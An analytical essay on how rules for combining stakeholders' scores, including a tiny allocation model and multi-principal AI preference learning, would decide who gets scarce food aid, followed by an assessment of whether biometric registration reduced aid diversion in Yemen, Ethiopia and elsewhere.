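The Nash product multiplies the scores together. The mathematician John Nash proposed it in 1950 as a solution to bargaining between two people. It favours options that everyone finds tolerable: scores of 5 and 5 give 25, while 9 and 1 give only 9, although both pairs add up to 10. Here the products are 0 for A, 2,688 for B, 810 for C and 96 for D, so B and C get the places again. A comes last because the government scored it zero, which makes its product zero however highly the others scored it.

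The Borda count, which WeBuildAI used to combine its participants' rankings, uses only the order of the scores and ignores their size. With four households, a first choice earns three points, a second two, a third one and a last none. A and B total 7 points each and the other two households total 6 and 4, so A and B get the places.

A hard constraint is a condition that the result must meet whatever the scores are. The agency could require that the household in most urgent need, which is A by the agency's own scores, always gets a place. If the equal sum then fills the other place, A and B get the places. Unlike a large weight, a constraint holds even when there is enough support for other households to override the weight.

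| Rule | A | B | C | D | Places go to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sum | 22 | 29 | 25 | 17 | B and C |
| Nash product | 0 | 2,688 | 810 | 96 | B and C |
| Borda count | 7 | 7 | 6 | 4 | A and B |
| Most urgent household first, then equal sum | placed | 29 | 25 | 17 | A and B |

Every rule gives B a place and leaves D out. The dispute is only about A and C, with two parties on each side, and the choice of rule settles it. After seeing the scores, a donor will argue for the sum and an agency for the Borda count. The parties could reduce this problem by agreeing on a rule before anyone scores a household and keeping it for many rounds. But a government that expects to object very strongly to a few families can still guess that the Nash product will suit it.

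Even the instruction "use the Nash product" leaves open whether to multiply the parties' scores for each household or for each pair. Nash's method compares whole outcomes, so it would add each party's scores for a pair of households before multiplying. A and B together give the donor 11, the government 6, the agency 18 and the recipients 16, for a product of 19,008. B and C still win with 29,920, but A and B come second, so the government's zero for A no longer works as a veto.

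### Whose scores count, and in what units

Without the government's scores, the totals are 22, 23, 15 and 16. A and B get the places, and C falls from second to fourth.

The result depends on the government's weight as well as on whether the government is included. If that weight is w and the others stay at 1, A has 22 points and C has 15 + 10w, so C beats A whenever w is above 0.7. Two officials who agree that the government should count for less than the others could therefore still choose different families, for example if one sets w at 0.6 and the other at 0.8.

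The number of seats also affects the result. Suppose a second donor joins with the same opinions as the first. The Borda totals become 8, 9, 9 and 4, and C takes A's place, although the second donor brings no new opinion about any household.

A bigger difficulty is that the government could have different reasons for giving a zero. If the ministry scored A at zero because the father deserted, the score should get no weight under the principle of impartiality. If it did so because A already receives a state pension, the score is useful information. The agency can't tell which from the number alone, so it has to ask for reasons and throw out scores that have nothing to do with need, which makes it a trustee again. A combining rule can share influence among acceptable wishes, but somebody has to decide first which wishes are acceptable.

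Even if all the scores pass that test, they may not be comparable. A ministry clerk may give 10 to anyone the minister has mentioned, while a hungry father gives 9 to something his children can't do without. If a 10 from the government reflects a preference only as strong as a 5 from the other parties, the government's scores should be halved. The totals then become 22, 26, 20 and 16.5, and A and B get the places.

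The Nash product avoids this problem, because halving one party's scores halves every product and leaves their order unchanged. But the order does depend on where each party sets zero. If the government added 5 to each of its scores by using a scale from 5 to 15, A's product would be 1,350 and C's 1,215, and A would get in. The same change would not affect the order of the sums, since every household's sum would rise by 5. Nash defined zero as what a party gets if the talks fail. But that makes threats matter again, because a party that loses little when talks fail gets a better deal.

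Another remedy is to give each party 100 points to share among the households in proportion to its scores. The totals are then about 84, 127, 122 and 67, so B and C get the places. This method assumes that every party has the same amount at stake, but a family that loses the decision goes hungry, which is much worse than the awkward meeting a donor official would face.

### Arrow's theorem

If nobody can compare the strength of the parties' wishes, it is tempting to use only their rankings. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that this has a price. Suppose there are at least three options, and we want a method that meets four conditions:

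- It turns any set of individual rankings into one consistent ranking, so that if A is above B and B is above C, A is above C.
- If every party ranks one household above another, so does the combined ranking.
- The combined order of two households depends only on how the parties order those two.
- No party is a dictator whose ranking always prevails.

Arrow showed that no method meets all four.

Majority voting fails the first condition because majority preferences can be circular. If three parties rank three households A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two parties prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

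The Borda count fails the third, as the four households show. If D leaves the settlement, each party gives the remaining households two points, one and none, and A, B and C all end up with 4. No party has changed how it ranks A and C, but A's lead over C has disappeared. A ministry that favours C would therefore have a reason to get D struck off the register, even though D was never going to get a place.

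The theorem still allows some rules to be better than others, and an agency may reasonably decide that the third condition matters least. It also does not apply to scores whose strengths can be compared. An agency that is willing to judge that a month without food outweighs a donor's embarrassment can use a weighted sum and meet versions of all four conditions. However, the agency has then made the comparison between parties itself, and they may dispute its judgment.

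### What the parties gain by lying

The example so far assumes that every party reports its true scores. Suppose that, under the equal sum, the recipients report 10 for A instead of 9, and 0 for C instead of 3. A now has 23 points and C has 22, so A and B get the places. By the recipients' true scores, this outcome is worth 16, compared with 10 under honest reporting. But the donor can respond by reporting 0 for A and 10 for C, which gets C a place again. If all four parties exaggerate about A and C as much as the scale allows, both households have 20 points, and the totals no longer help anyone choose between them.

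A party can also gain by lying under the Borda count. Suppose the government, whose second choice is B, ranks it last by reporting the order C, D, A, B. The totals for A, B, C and D become 8, 5, 6 and 5, so the places go to A and to C, the government's favourite. B, the one household that every party liked, loses its place.

Computer scientists have studied this problem in what they call assistance games, in which an AI system acts for a person whose goals it has to infer from the person's behaviour. With one person, both sides want the system to learn the truth. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, extended the model to several people who want different things. The system estimates what each person wants, combines the estimates by a rule such as the sum or the minimum, and then acts. Each person's own payoff is:

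payoff = α × (reward from the person's own actions) + (1 − α) × (reward from what the system does afterwards)

When α is small, most of a person's reward comes from influencing the system. Fickinger and colleagues show that a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard then applies. Among rules that don't involve chance, only dictatorships and rules with just two possible outcomes give everyone a best strategy regardless of what the others do.

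The agency could use a two-outcome rule by giving B a place and holding a vote between A and C. Nobody would have a reason to lie, but here the vote would be tied at two each. Whoever picked the two finalists would also have made much of the decision already.

The agency could instead draw one party at random and let it fill both places. B would then have a three-in-four chance of a place, A and C one in two, and D one in four. Every party can be honest about its wishes, but the ministry looking for the deserter has a one-in-four chance of picking the families.

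Fickinger and colleagues also simulated two people guiding a system around a small grid, using a standard machine-learning method that infers goals from behaviour. A simulated person did best by acting honestly when paired with one partner, but did better by misleading the system when paired with another. An agency therefore can't infer from a party's honesty in one negotiation that it will be honest in a different one.

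One way to discourage lying is to make people live with the choices they claim to prefer. In another version of the game, people act for themselves before the system takes over, so anyone who pretends to prefer a worse option has to put up with it. If this phase is long enough, they no longer benefit from lying. In a short version with three voters and three options, this removed the incentive to lie in only one ninth of all possible cases. A follow-up that December, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), showed that people reveal what they want if they earn a large enough share of the total reward through their own work.

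A donor can meet that condition because it can spend its own money on the families it says it cares about. The family in the school building can't meet it, because it has almost nothing to spend and nearly all its reward depends on the allocation, so its α is close to zero. The method therefore works worst for the party with the most to lose. Economists also have schemes that charge each party for the losses its vote causes to others, but these have the same drawback, since it would be wrong to charge a hungry family.

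Fickinger and colleagues proved that a system which learns only each person's first choice can keep missing the option with the highest total, even if everyone is honest. In the settlement, the first choices are C, C, A and A, so a system that learned only those would never identify B as the option with the highest total.

### Training one model on everybody's answers

An agency might prefer to avoid formulas and let a model learn from examples. Staff, officials, donors and recipients would each see two households at a time and say which should come first. The usual method, which developers also use to train chatbots on human feedback, gives each household a score u and fits the scores so that they predict the answers:

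probability of choosing A over C = e^u(A) ÷ (e^u(A) + e^u(C))

This amounts to choosing the Borda count, though it looks like choosing no combining rule at all, by a mathematical result that Nowak cites. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved the result in *Distributional Preference Learning* for models that do not know who gave each answer. It holds because an option's score depends on how often it wins its comparisons, averaged over everyone who answered. In the example, each of the four parties compares each household with its three rivals, so each household is in 12 comparisons. A and B win 7 each, C wins 6 and D wins 4, and these are the Borda totals. The agency would give the places to A and B, even though nobody had proposed the Borda count.

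This assumes that every party answers equally often. If the ministry's clerks supply half the answers, the ministry in effect has half the votes.

More data would not help, because comparisons do not show how strongly people feel. Suppose the government's true score for C were 6.5 instead of 10. The government would still rank the households in the same order, so every comparison would come out the same. But C's sum would be 21.5, and A, with 22, would deserve the place under the equal sum. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average strength of people's wishes from comparisons alone.

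Their example of the harm to minorities is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and prefer not to read about grants for poor students, so the training teaches it to mention the grants less. Suppose 80 families in a camp would each gain 1 unit of benefit from extra soap, and 20 would each gain 10 units from special food for malnourished children. The food would do more good in total, 200 units compared with 80, but a model trained on the families' answers will favour soap because 80% of the answers did.

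But ignoring strength of feeling sometimes protects people. Under the Borda count, a ministry that loathes the deserter's family hurts that family's chances of aid no more than one that mildly prefers the other three.

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest training the model to give each option a range of scores, so that a wide range reveals disagreement. They tried this on chatbot data in which some people had judged answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. In one version, the model could explain 0.89 and 0.77 of the variation on the separate sets, but only 0.53 on the two combined. An agency could use such signs of disagreement to send contested households to a human, who would still have to settle the dispute.

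Asking a general-purpose chatbot to weigh the parties' views would probably hide their disagreement. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave large language models 14 choices between two patients who needed the same kidney, repeating the set 60 times per model. People had chosen the less popular patient 17% of the time, while the models did so between 0.2% and 6% of the time. In a separate test, the models rarely chose to toss a coin when offered the option. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may behave differently. But the parties in the settlement are split two against two over A and C, and a confident answer from a chatbot would hide that split from the ministry and the family.

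### Reading the weights off past decisions

A programme can favour some people without stating how much weight it gives to each person's gain. *What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) presents a way to infer a programme's welfare weights, which measure how much one person's gain counts relative to another's, from what the programme did. Suppose a programme gives two households equal priority, although a payment would bring the first 10 units of benefit and the second 5. The programme is then treating each unit of benefit to the second household as worth twice as much as a unit to the first.

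The full method uses several kinds of benefit:

value of helping a household = welfare weight × (b₁ × gain in consumption + b₂ × gain in health + b₃ × gain in schooling + a)

The b's are the values the programme puts on each outcome, and a is the value it puts on helping at all, regardless of the measured effect. The researchers first estimate how much each household gains, then search for the weights that make the programme's actual ranking most likely.

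They tried it on PROGRESA, an anti-poverty programme that Mexico's government began in 1997. It paid poor families about $20 a month on average and ranked them using a statistical model called a proxy means test. Of the 506 villages in its evaluation, officials chose 320 at random to start in 1998 and made the other 186 wait until 2000. Comparing the two groups shows how much different kinds of household gained.

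PROGRESA ranked indigenous households about 60% higher than otherwise similar ones, but its payments also raised their consumption by much more. When Björkegren and colleagues accounted for this, their main estimate of the programme's welfare weight was 17.4% lower for indigenous households, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.2% to 22.5% lower.

The sign of that estimate is less certain than the interval suggests. It turned positive when they measured consumption in pesos instead of on a logarithmic scale, or when they assumed that the programme gave much less weight to consumption. In most versions, though, the ranking made the programme look more favourable to indigenous households than it was. Their summary for general readers, VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), reports "some evidence" that the programme slightly disfavoured these households, which seems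 about right.

If the programme had counted every household's gain equally, it would have ranked indigenous households far higher than it did. A programme designed only to raise school attendance would have moved richer families up the list instead. So parties who agree that everyone should count equally can still produce very different lists if they disagree about which benefits matter.

The researchers surveyed 429 Mexican residents in 2023, and the typical answer gave indigenous households about 6.5% more weight than non-indigenous ones. A formula the government introduced in 2003 implied 6.2%. The similarity may be a coincidence, given the 20 years between them, but the comparison shows how an audit could check a programme against public opinion.

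The same method could reveal who really controls an aid list. If families from the president's home district get a high weight after allowing for how much they gain from aid, the government's wishes probably counted for more than the agency admits. According to VoxDev, local charities could run such an audit without official permission. But they would need good estimates of who gains how much. The best estimates come from trials that make some people wait, and few relief agencies would withhold food at random.

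An inferred weight may also not reflect what officials intended. PROGRESA's designers may not have known how much more indigenous households would gain, in which case they could hardly have meant to discount those gains. The method also relies on some traits, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34, that affect a household's gain but that officials did not care about in themselves. If officials did care about them, the estimated weights would be wrong.

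### AllotNet

AllotNet, which Nowak described in November 2026, is an attempt to build a combining rule from the public's moral judgements instead of the wishes of a donor, government or agency. It is a tiny machine-learning model with 23,550 adjustable numbers. The 120 that hold its moral weights are laid out in a table that a person can read.

Each dilemma in the questionnaire breaks its options down into seven moral criteria. The model has eight sets of weights, each representing a broad way of judging, and uses a participant's language, country and other details to estimate which mixture fits that person. A written formula then turns a real household's registration form into scores on the same seven criteria. A separate neural network predicts how aid would change the household's food consumption, debts and savings. A planner then compares up to 81 aid packages for each household and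 buys whichever meets the most weighted need per dollar, until the budget runs out.

By default, AllotNet does not use any weights it has learned for particular groups of recipients or for people who resemble the participant. The aim is to detect prejudice in the answers and keep it out of decisions.

Because the model accounts for who is answering, it avoids the problem that Siththaranjan and colleagues identified, at least while it is learning. But the planner needs a single set of weights for the seven criteria, which a person can set. The criteria are not neutral either. After the last dilemma, participants read that splitting a choice into seven criteria is itself a moral decision.

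Nowak tested whether the model could recover moral views that he had assigned in advance to a simulated population, which gave 104 million responses. The model passed all 16 of his tests and put the seven criteria in the right order. This is a sensible way to find errors in software, but it can't show whether real people's judgements fall into eight distinct groups. Nowak also says that the planner's good results are not evidence that it would help real households.

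He also ran the finished model on four real household surveys, from Somalia, Bangladesh, Libya and Colombia. In all but the Libyan survey, its scores correlated fairly well (0.70 to 0.80) with a standard measure of food consumption. This is weak support for the model, because that measure is one of its inputs. In the Libyan survey, where every income figure was a guess, the correlation was 0.29.

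The most useful result comes from Nowak's test of the planner, which had $12 million to spend on 400,000 invented households. Of the 1,000 households with the highest moral scores, only 384 got anything. The others were just as needy, but their basic needs cost a median of $163 a month, compared with $105 for those who got aid. Larger households cost more to help, but the planner counts closing a gap for eight people the same as closing that gap for two. A household ranked 221,544th got aid because its small gap cost only $40 to close.

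A family of six would do badly under this rule, whatever moral weights the public supplied. Multiplying each household's benefit by the number of people in it would be an obvious correction, but also another moral choice by the designer.

Nowak is chief technology officer of an organisation called OMNIAID, and the study's ethics application declares a conflict of interest because he intends to train a model that supports allocation decisions. Registering the study's plan in advance gives some protection against adjusting the analysis to suit that aim. The names of the seven criteria will stay secret until August 2030 so that they don't influence participants. Nowak plans to release the software only after they are public, so no agency should be using hidden criteria before then. But until 2030 outsiders can't check whether the list leaves out something recipients care about.

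People who never need aid have little reason to lie in the questionnaire, but they have the weakest claim to decide. Refugees have a much better claim, but they will have good reason to exaggerate once they know that their answers affect rations. An agency could reduce the temptation by asking about criteria months before a distribution, when families can't be sure which answers will help them, although a family of eight would still know to say that household size matters.

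## Does biometric registration stop diversion? Yemen and Ethiopia

Even after the parties settle the list of recipients, food can go to people who aren't on it. WFP, and donors who have to account to taxpayers, argue that scanning fingerprints, irises or faces would prevent much of this. The Houthis resisted the scans for years, and in 2019 WFP stopped food rations for 850,000 people in their capital while the two sides argued about controls. How much hunger and risk the scans can justify depends partly on how much theft they prevent.

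### What a fingerprint can detect

Biometric registration catches people who register twice, because the second scan matches the first. It also catches recipients invented by a clerk, because they have no fingerprints to scan. If staff scan people again at each distribution, they can stop someone from collecting with a stolen card. Traditional fingerprint systems can do all of this without machine learning.

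Food also goes missing in ways that have nothing to do with identity.

| How the food goes missing | Can a fingerprint detect it? |
|---|---|
| One person registers twice | Yes, if staff check the match and remove the extra record |
| An official invents recipients | Yes, unless real people lend their fingers |
| Someone collects another family's ration | Yes, if staff scan people at every distribution |
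| A truck takes food before distribution | Only indirectly, because fewer people than expected will have scanned |
| Staff hand out short rations | No |
| An official puts friends on the list | No |
| Fighters take food from families afterwards | No |

Suppose an agency sends 100 sacks to a town, one for each household on its list. Of these, 20 are trucked away before distribution, 8 go to duplicate or invented households, and 12 go to an official's friends. Eligible families receive the other 60, but fighters take a tenth of those on the road home, which leaves 54. If scans remove every duplicate and invented household and their sacks go to eligible families, those families receive 68 and keep about 61. They gain about 7 sacks, but about 39 of the 100 still go to the wrong people.

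Scans may also make other thefts harder to hide. A manager who sells 20 sacks usually has to forge 20 signatures to balance the books, and fingerprints are much harder to forge. Without the 20 scans, head office would see that 20 households had not collected their food. The manager could get round this by making families scan for a full ration and giving them only part of it, and families that depend on him may not complain.

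### What WFP found in 2018

In 2018 WFP began investigating repeated reports that food aid was on sale in Sana'a, the Houthi-held capital. It announced in December that a local partner linked to the Houthi education ministry had committed fraud. Monitors had gathered photographs and other evidence of trucks illicitly taking food from distribution centres. They also found that local officials were manipulating the choice of recipients and that distribution records were being falsified.

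WFP (2019) estimated in a briefing to its board that 1,200 tonnes of food might have left storage at seven centres in August and September. That would feed 40,000 people for both months at 15 kilograms per person per month. Sixty percent of the intended recipients who answered the monitors' questions had received nothing. People served by the same partner in Sa'ada, in the far north, were getting a third of their ration.

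The 1,200 tonnes were less than 1% of the food WFP supplied through general distributions across Yemen in an average two-month period that year. But monitors visited only a third of distribution points in 2018, so the true loss could have been far larger. UN News' *The ‘abuse of food relief in Yemen’ must end now* (2019) quotes a warning that nobody could be sure how widespread the problem was.

Fingerprint checks might have exposed the false records, but they would not have stopped the trucks diverting food, the short rations or the officials who chose their own recipients. WFP discovered all of these without biometrics, by sending people to look and asking families what they had received.

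WFP demanded a ban on selling food aid, an investigation of the traders, punishment for the partner's staff and the freedom to choose recipients itself. At first the Houthis seemed willing. By 7 January 2019 their prime minister had signed a ban on sales, and their aid authority had publicly approved biometric registration.

### The dispute over who would hold the data

In early April the Houthis asked WFP to stop registering people. Sources close to the talks told El Yaakoubi and Barrington that Houthi leaders had realised the system would bypass their supervision (*Yemen's Houthis and WFP dispute aid control as millions starve*). Mohammed Ali al-Houthi, a senior leader, said WFP was violating Yemeni law by insisting on control of the data. The Houthis wanted the Sana'a-based Social Welfare Fund to run the registration. They also objected to WFP taking money from Saudi Arabia and the United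 Arab Emirates, which led the coalition fighting them.

WFP replied that it was independent of its funders and needed a way to verify for itself that food reached hungry people. *Humanitarian Biometrics in Yemen* (Clausen and Oliveira Martins, 2021) adds two practical arguments for WFP's position. Many Yemenis have no identity documents, and people can steal or alter paper ones. Registration also makes it easier to keep helping a family that has to flee to another district.

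The Houthis also alleged that WFP might be a front for intelligence work. Clausen and Oliveira Martins think WFP's partnership with Palantir made this more believable. The suspicion was not absurd, because a list of people and where they are would interest any army fighting the Houthis. But the Houthis asked for control of the register a few months after WFP caught a partner linked to their education ministry stealing food. WFP could not use a list kept by the Houthis to check whether they were stealing.

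Al-Houthi said his side had offered alternatives, including ration cards and cash. Cards would have had the same weakness as the list if a Houthi body could print extra ones. Cash was a better idea because there would have been no food to truck away, but officials could still have put their friends on the list and fighters could have taxed the money.

### The 2019 suspension

On 20 June 2019 WFP halted food rations in Sana'a city (Reuters, *World Food Programme to resume food aid in Yemen's Sanaa*, 2019), but it kept feeding malnourished children and pregnant and nursing women. According to WFP's *World Food Programme begins partial suspension of aid in Yemen*, the suspension was a last resort after talks on controls had stalled.

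In NRC's *Yemenis welcome return of food aid in Sanaa*, Juma'a Saleh, a mother of eight in the city, described the two months without rations. She often had no food for her children, and she borrowed money from neighbours and couldn't repay it. Her family spent what it had on food, so her daughter went without medicine for a kidney condition.

Alan Gelb of the Center for Global Development argued in Devex's *Biometrics disagreement leads to food aid suspension in Yemen* that an agency should stop deliveries if nothing will get through without the new system. He considered the choice harder if half of the food was arriving.

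Suppose half the food reaches recipients, and better controls would raise the share to three-quarters. During a two-month suspension, recipients lose 2 × ½, or one month of food. With the controls, they then receive an extra quarter of a month's food every month, so they recover the loss after four months. This assumes that the controls start as soon as deliveries resume, and that later food makes up for earlier hunger, which is untrue for a small child.

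The suspension led the Houthis to sign an agreement on 3 August. They promised to let in the staff and equipment for an independent registration and to give WFP access wherever it needed to work. WFP would register 9 million people and could later pay some of them in cash, according to WFP's *World Food Programme welcomes progress on key accountability measures* (2019). Rations resumed later that month.

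### A server room in Yemen and 60,000 people

The four months passed without any biometric controls in Houthi territory. WFP noted in a January 2020 audit that the two sides were still discussing how to carry out the agreement. In February a Houthi official again called WFP's demand to control the data illegal, and UN officials were planning to scale down aid in the north because conditions there had become so bad (Biometric Update's *WFP biometric aid delivery system still not fully launched in Yemen*).

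The two sides reached a further agreement that month, and WFP then set up a joint data centre. The registration devices would stay off the internet, and WFP would store the data in a jointly held server room inside Yemen, according to Biometric Update's *Report weights transparency and privacy of biometrics for Yemen humanitarian aid*. This was a sensible compromise between WFP's demand for control and the Houthis' objection to data leaving the country, but it put the server within reach of Houthi soldiers.

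A pilot in June 2021 registered about 60,000 people, less than 1% of the 9.6 million whom WFP planned to register next. When auditors visited in May 2022, the Houthis had not approved that stage (WFP, 2022), and WFP had no fallback plan in case they never did.

In December 2021 Yemen's recognised government, the Houthis' enemy, had also stopped the scans by telling local authorities not to let any organisation carry out biometric registration. By then WFP had scanned 2.3 million people, mainly in the south. Protecting thieves in their own ranks may therefore not have been the Houthis' only reason for resisting. Both governments may have wanted control of the data, or both may have profited from poorly checked lists of recipients. Elizabeth Dickinson of the International Crisis Group told Devex that both sides had diverted aid.

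In the north, WFP used spreadsheets instead. Staff looked for duplicates within each partner's list and between partners in the same province, but not between provinces, so a family could register in two provinces undetected. WFP also made 272,000 calls in 2021 to ask recipients whether their food had arrived.

The auditors were also worried about transport. WFP had set up five warehouses where its staff could check food on the way to distribution points. In 2021 half of the food, 537,000 tonnes, bypassed the warehouses and went straight from ports and mills to distribution points, because it had arrived late and people needed it at once. Partners and monitors reported allegations that people had stolen food or swapped it for something else along the supply chain. Even scanning every recipient in Yemen would not have told WFP whether food had been stolen or swapped before it reached the distribution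 points.

### The 2023 pause

By 2023, the recipient lists were five years old and WFP was short of money. It wanted to cut the number of people receiving rations in the north from 9.5 million to 6.5 million. After nearly a year of talks without a deal, it stopped the rations, according to The Media Line's *WFP Halts Food Aid in Houthi-Controlled Yemen Amid Funding Shortage*. WFP USA's *WFP Pauses Food Distributions in Northern Areas of Yemen* warned that stocks were almost gone and that restarting could take four months even with an immediate agreement.

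The Houthis accepted the smaller number in principle that December, but emergency rations did not resume until August 2024. The summary of an independent evaluation (WFP, 2025) lists political sensitivities, poor access to communities, and disagreement over data sharing and control among the obstacles to the new lists. Biometrics was therefore part of the background to the pause, but WFP stopped the food because it could not afford 9.5 million rations and had no agreement on whom to drop.

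The evaluators found that the pause worsened severe hunger and that WFP lacked adequate safeguards for the most vulnerable people. The pause also damaged WFP's reputation for neutrality and independence. In May 2024 WFP made a single emergency distribution in the worst-hit districts of two provinces, and food insecurity fell notably among the families it reached. This drop is fairly good evidence that the missing rations had caused much of the hunger.

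Outdated lists may have done more harm than duplicate registrations. Some households had stayed on them for years without having to show that they still needed food, while people who had just fled the front line received only one emergency ration. The full report (WFP, 2025) gives the example of Al Makha, a coastal district then under the recognised government. Local officials said that the number of displaced people needing food had doubled since 2019 to 200,000, while WFP was helping about 50,000. A fingerprint can confirm that a man is the person who registered in 2018, but it can't show whether he still needs food or identify a family that nobody registered.

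WFP eventually re-registered people without biometrics in a pilot in three northern districts. Families brought national identity documents, and staff applied a fixed rule made up of ten criteria for including households and nine for excluding them. WFP also used a statistical model to estimate how vulnerable each household was. It considered the pilot a success and drafted an agreement to cover all 221 northern districts by August 2025, according to an audit by WFP (2025).

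This was WFP's assessment of its own registration exercise, so it is weak evidence that less food went missing. The method also required people to register in person at a desk, and Houthi restrictions on women's movement could keep a household of women from getting there. A fingerprint scan would have had the same problem.

### What the scans found in the south

The same audit contains the most direct evidence on duplicates in Yemen. Biometric matching had flagged 55,035 records as duplicates, or 5% of those held by WFP's office in Aden, in the south. If all of them were drawing rations, removing them would free up to 5% of the food for other people. But staff had not yet reviewed the matches, so nobody knew how many were genuine, and the scans could not yet have saved any of that food.

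WFP's attempt to shorten the southern list is less encouraging. In 2024 it tried to cut the number of recipients from 3.6 million to 2.5 million, but several provinces and communities resisted, and it got down only to 3.4 million. WFP's own analysts found many errors in the new list, which wrongly included some people and wrongly left out others. WFP had collected most of its fingerprints in the south, but it still could not fully control who was on the list there.

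### Why WFP left the north

The Houthis detained eight UN staff in January 2025, seven of them from WFP, and one WFP employee died in detention in February. In March Houthi forces seized a WFP warehouse in Sa'ada, and WFP stopped shipping food to the north. In April the United States ended its funding for WFP's work in Yemen. On 31 August the Houthis raided WFP's offices, including its headquarters in Sana'a, and in September WFP suspended all its work in Houthi territory. WFP's *Yemen Annual Country Report 2025* reports that contributions fell by 72% that year.

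In January 2026 UN officials said that WFP would end its operations in northern Yemen and the contracts of its remaining 365 staff there. They blamed insecurity and a lack of money (Hallam, 2026, *Yemen*). The Houthis had accused UN staff of spying, without offering evidence. The earlier dispute over data may have contributed to that suspicion, but officials did not cite biometric registration as a reason for leaving.

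Egeland, who heads the Norwegian Refugee Council, visited Sana'a in November 2026 and said millions of people in the north were starving. He blamed Houthi interference and detentions, but also foreign sanctions and aid cuts, and said only WFP could feed everyone there. The Houthis were still holding 71 UN employees, according to Al-Monitor's *'Millions starving' in Yemen's north, NGO head tells AFP* (2026).

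Nobody appears to have said publicly what became of the registration data. The human rights group CIHRS reported that Houthi forces confiscated laptops and servers when they stormed the offices of WFP and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, on 31 August. DW also reported that they took data storage devices. In The Media Line's *Houthis Detain Dozens of UN Staff in Sana'a*, a UN official described the seizure of more servers and computers during a later raid. The reports do not specify what was on the machines, which may have held the biometric records of the 60,000 people in the 2021 pilot, the much longer lists of names, or only office files.

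Moving front lines create a similar problem for people registered elsewhere. *World Food Programme ramps up response in Yemen as hunger fears escalate* (Slodkowski, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Houthi fighters had seized Yemen's Red Sea coast that year. Some people who gave WFP their fingerprints under the recognised government may now live under the Houthis.

### Ethiopia

In 2023, American and UN officials uncovered theft of food aid in Ethiopia on a scale they called historic. The national government had reportedly helped carry out the theft. The officials stopped some deliveries in March and later cut off food aid to the whole country, which affected 20 million people, more than 20 times as many as the suspension in Sana'a. They wanted to make biometric scans a condition of handing out any more food, according to Biometric Update's *Can biometrics put a dent in humanitarian aid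 theft?*, which draws on Associated Press reporting.

If the government was involved, scans alone probably could not have solved the problem. Officials who help steal food can usually also add people to the recipient list, and those people have real fingerprints to register. The officials may also control the warehouses and roads. Scans at each distribution would have helped most by giving head office a count of the people who had collected food, to compare with the amount it had sent. But USAID's inspectors blamed thin monitoring and a shortage of staff to manage the grants.

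A nationwide halt also cuts off food to districts where nobody stole anything. Even if only half of the food had been reaching the right people, each month without deliveries would still have taken a month's food from 10 million of them. WFP's evaluators found that hunger worsened in Yemen during a pause that affected fewer than half as many people as Ethiopia's.

Donors often demand several controls at once. If agencies introduce scanners, new lists and more inspections together and theft then falls, people may credit the scanners for a drop that the inspections caused. A fair evaluation would have to separate these effects and weigh the hunger during the suspension against any reduction in theft.

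### Savings from removing duplicates

The best figures for the value of deduplication come from WFP, which credits its machine-learning service with saving more than $431,000 in Mali and expects it to save at least $4.7 million in 2026. Comparisons that used to take staff weeks can now take hours. WFP also says the service costs up to 50% less than other biometric systems, partly because it built the service on free, open-source models.

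These savings are probably real, but WFP calculated them itself. They measure food WFP did not hand out, so they include the rations of anyone removed by mistake. WFP also does not state whether it subtracted the cost of running the service.

The projected saving of $4.7 million is less than 1% of WFP's direct expenses in Yemen alone, which were $523 million in 2024, according to WFP's 2025 audit. The saving would still pay for millions of meals, which is a good reason to use the service. But it is no reason to expect much less theft in a place like Sana'a, where trucks were carrying the food away.

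Registration can also cost more than deduplication saves. WFP's Yemen office budgeted $17 million for one-off targeting and registration costs in the north, including 17 districts beyond the first three. That exercise did not involve biometrics.

### Ukraine without fingerprints

After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, aid agencies sent Ukrainians more than $1 billion in cash, many without collecting biometrics. The New Humanitarian's *You Don't Need to Demand Sensitive Biometric Data to Give Aid*, an article based on interviews with six aid workers, describes how these agencies registered people by national tax number or passport. They then shared encrypted and masked versions of the records to spot anyone claiming twice without putting everyone's details in a central database. Checking whether two tax numbers match requires only a fixed rule.

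This worked because most Ukrainians have a tax number. The government also enforced a data protection law and did not want foreign organisations collecting residents' biometrics. Charities depended less than usual on UN money, so they could refuse to collect biometrics. The Houthis had also objected to foreign control of Yemenis' data, but many of the people they governed had no identity papers. Even in southern Yemen, WFP's database accepted about 70 types of identity document, so a person could register twice with different documents, and simply comparing ID numbers would not reveal the duplicate.

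Ukraine is good evidence that agencies can look for duplicate claims without biometrics if nearly everyone has a unique number. The interviews do not measure how much fraud remained, so they can't establish that tax numbers worked as well as fingerprints would have. Ukraine is also weak evidence about food theft, because agencies there sent cash.

In Yemen a mixed approach might have worked. WFP could have accepted identity documents from people who had them and scanned the fingerprints only of those who didn't, which would have left far fewer fingerprints to dispute. The 2024 pilot suggests that the Houthis would have accepted the use of identity documents.

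### A trial that could settle the question

Answering this question requires a randomised trial in which every family keeps receiving food. In a country where the authorities allow biometric scans, researchers could randomly divide 300 distribution centres into four groups of 75. The first group would check papers or ration cards, with the usual monitoring. The second would check fingerprints instead. The third would check papers or cards but add surprise warehouse counts and interviews with recipients. The fourth would use both fingerprints and the extra monitoring.

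The main result should be the share of the food sent that eligible families receive and keep. Interviewers independent of the agency and the authorities would visit a random sample of homes, including unregistered ones, and ask what arrived and whether anyone took it afterwards. They would also record how many eligible people the scanners rejected and how many refused to be scanned. Counting the duplicates removed would not be enough, because that number can rise while truckloads of food are still being diverted.

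Three hundred centres should be about enough. Suppose eligible families normally keep 70% of the food, and scans raise this to 75%, an effect about as large as the share of duplicates in Aden. Suppose also that the figure varies between centres with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, each side of the comparison needs

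2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15² ÷ 5² ≈ 141 centres.

The trial would have 150 centres with scans and 150 without. WFP was supplying more than 4,000 distribution points in Yemen in 2021, so a large programme could run a trial of this size. Thieves might move to centres without scanners, which would make the scans look more effective than they are. Researchers could limit this by assigning whole districts to each group, though they would then need more centres.

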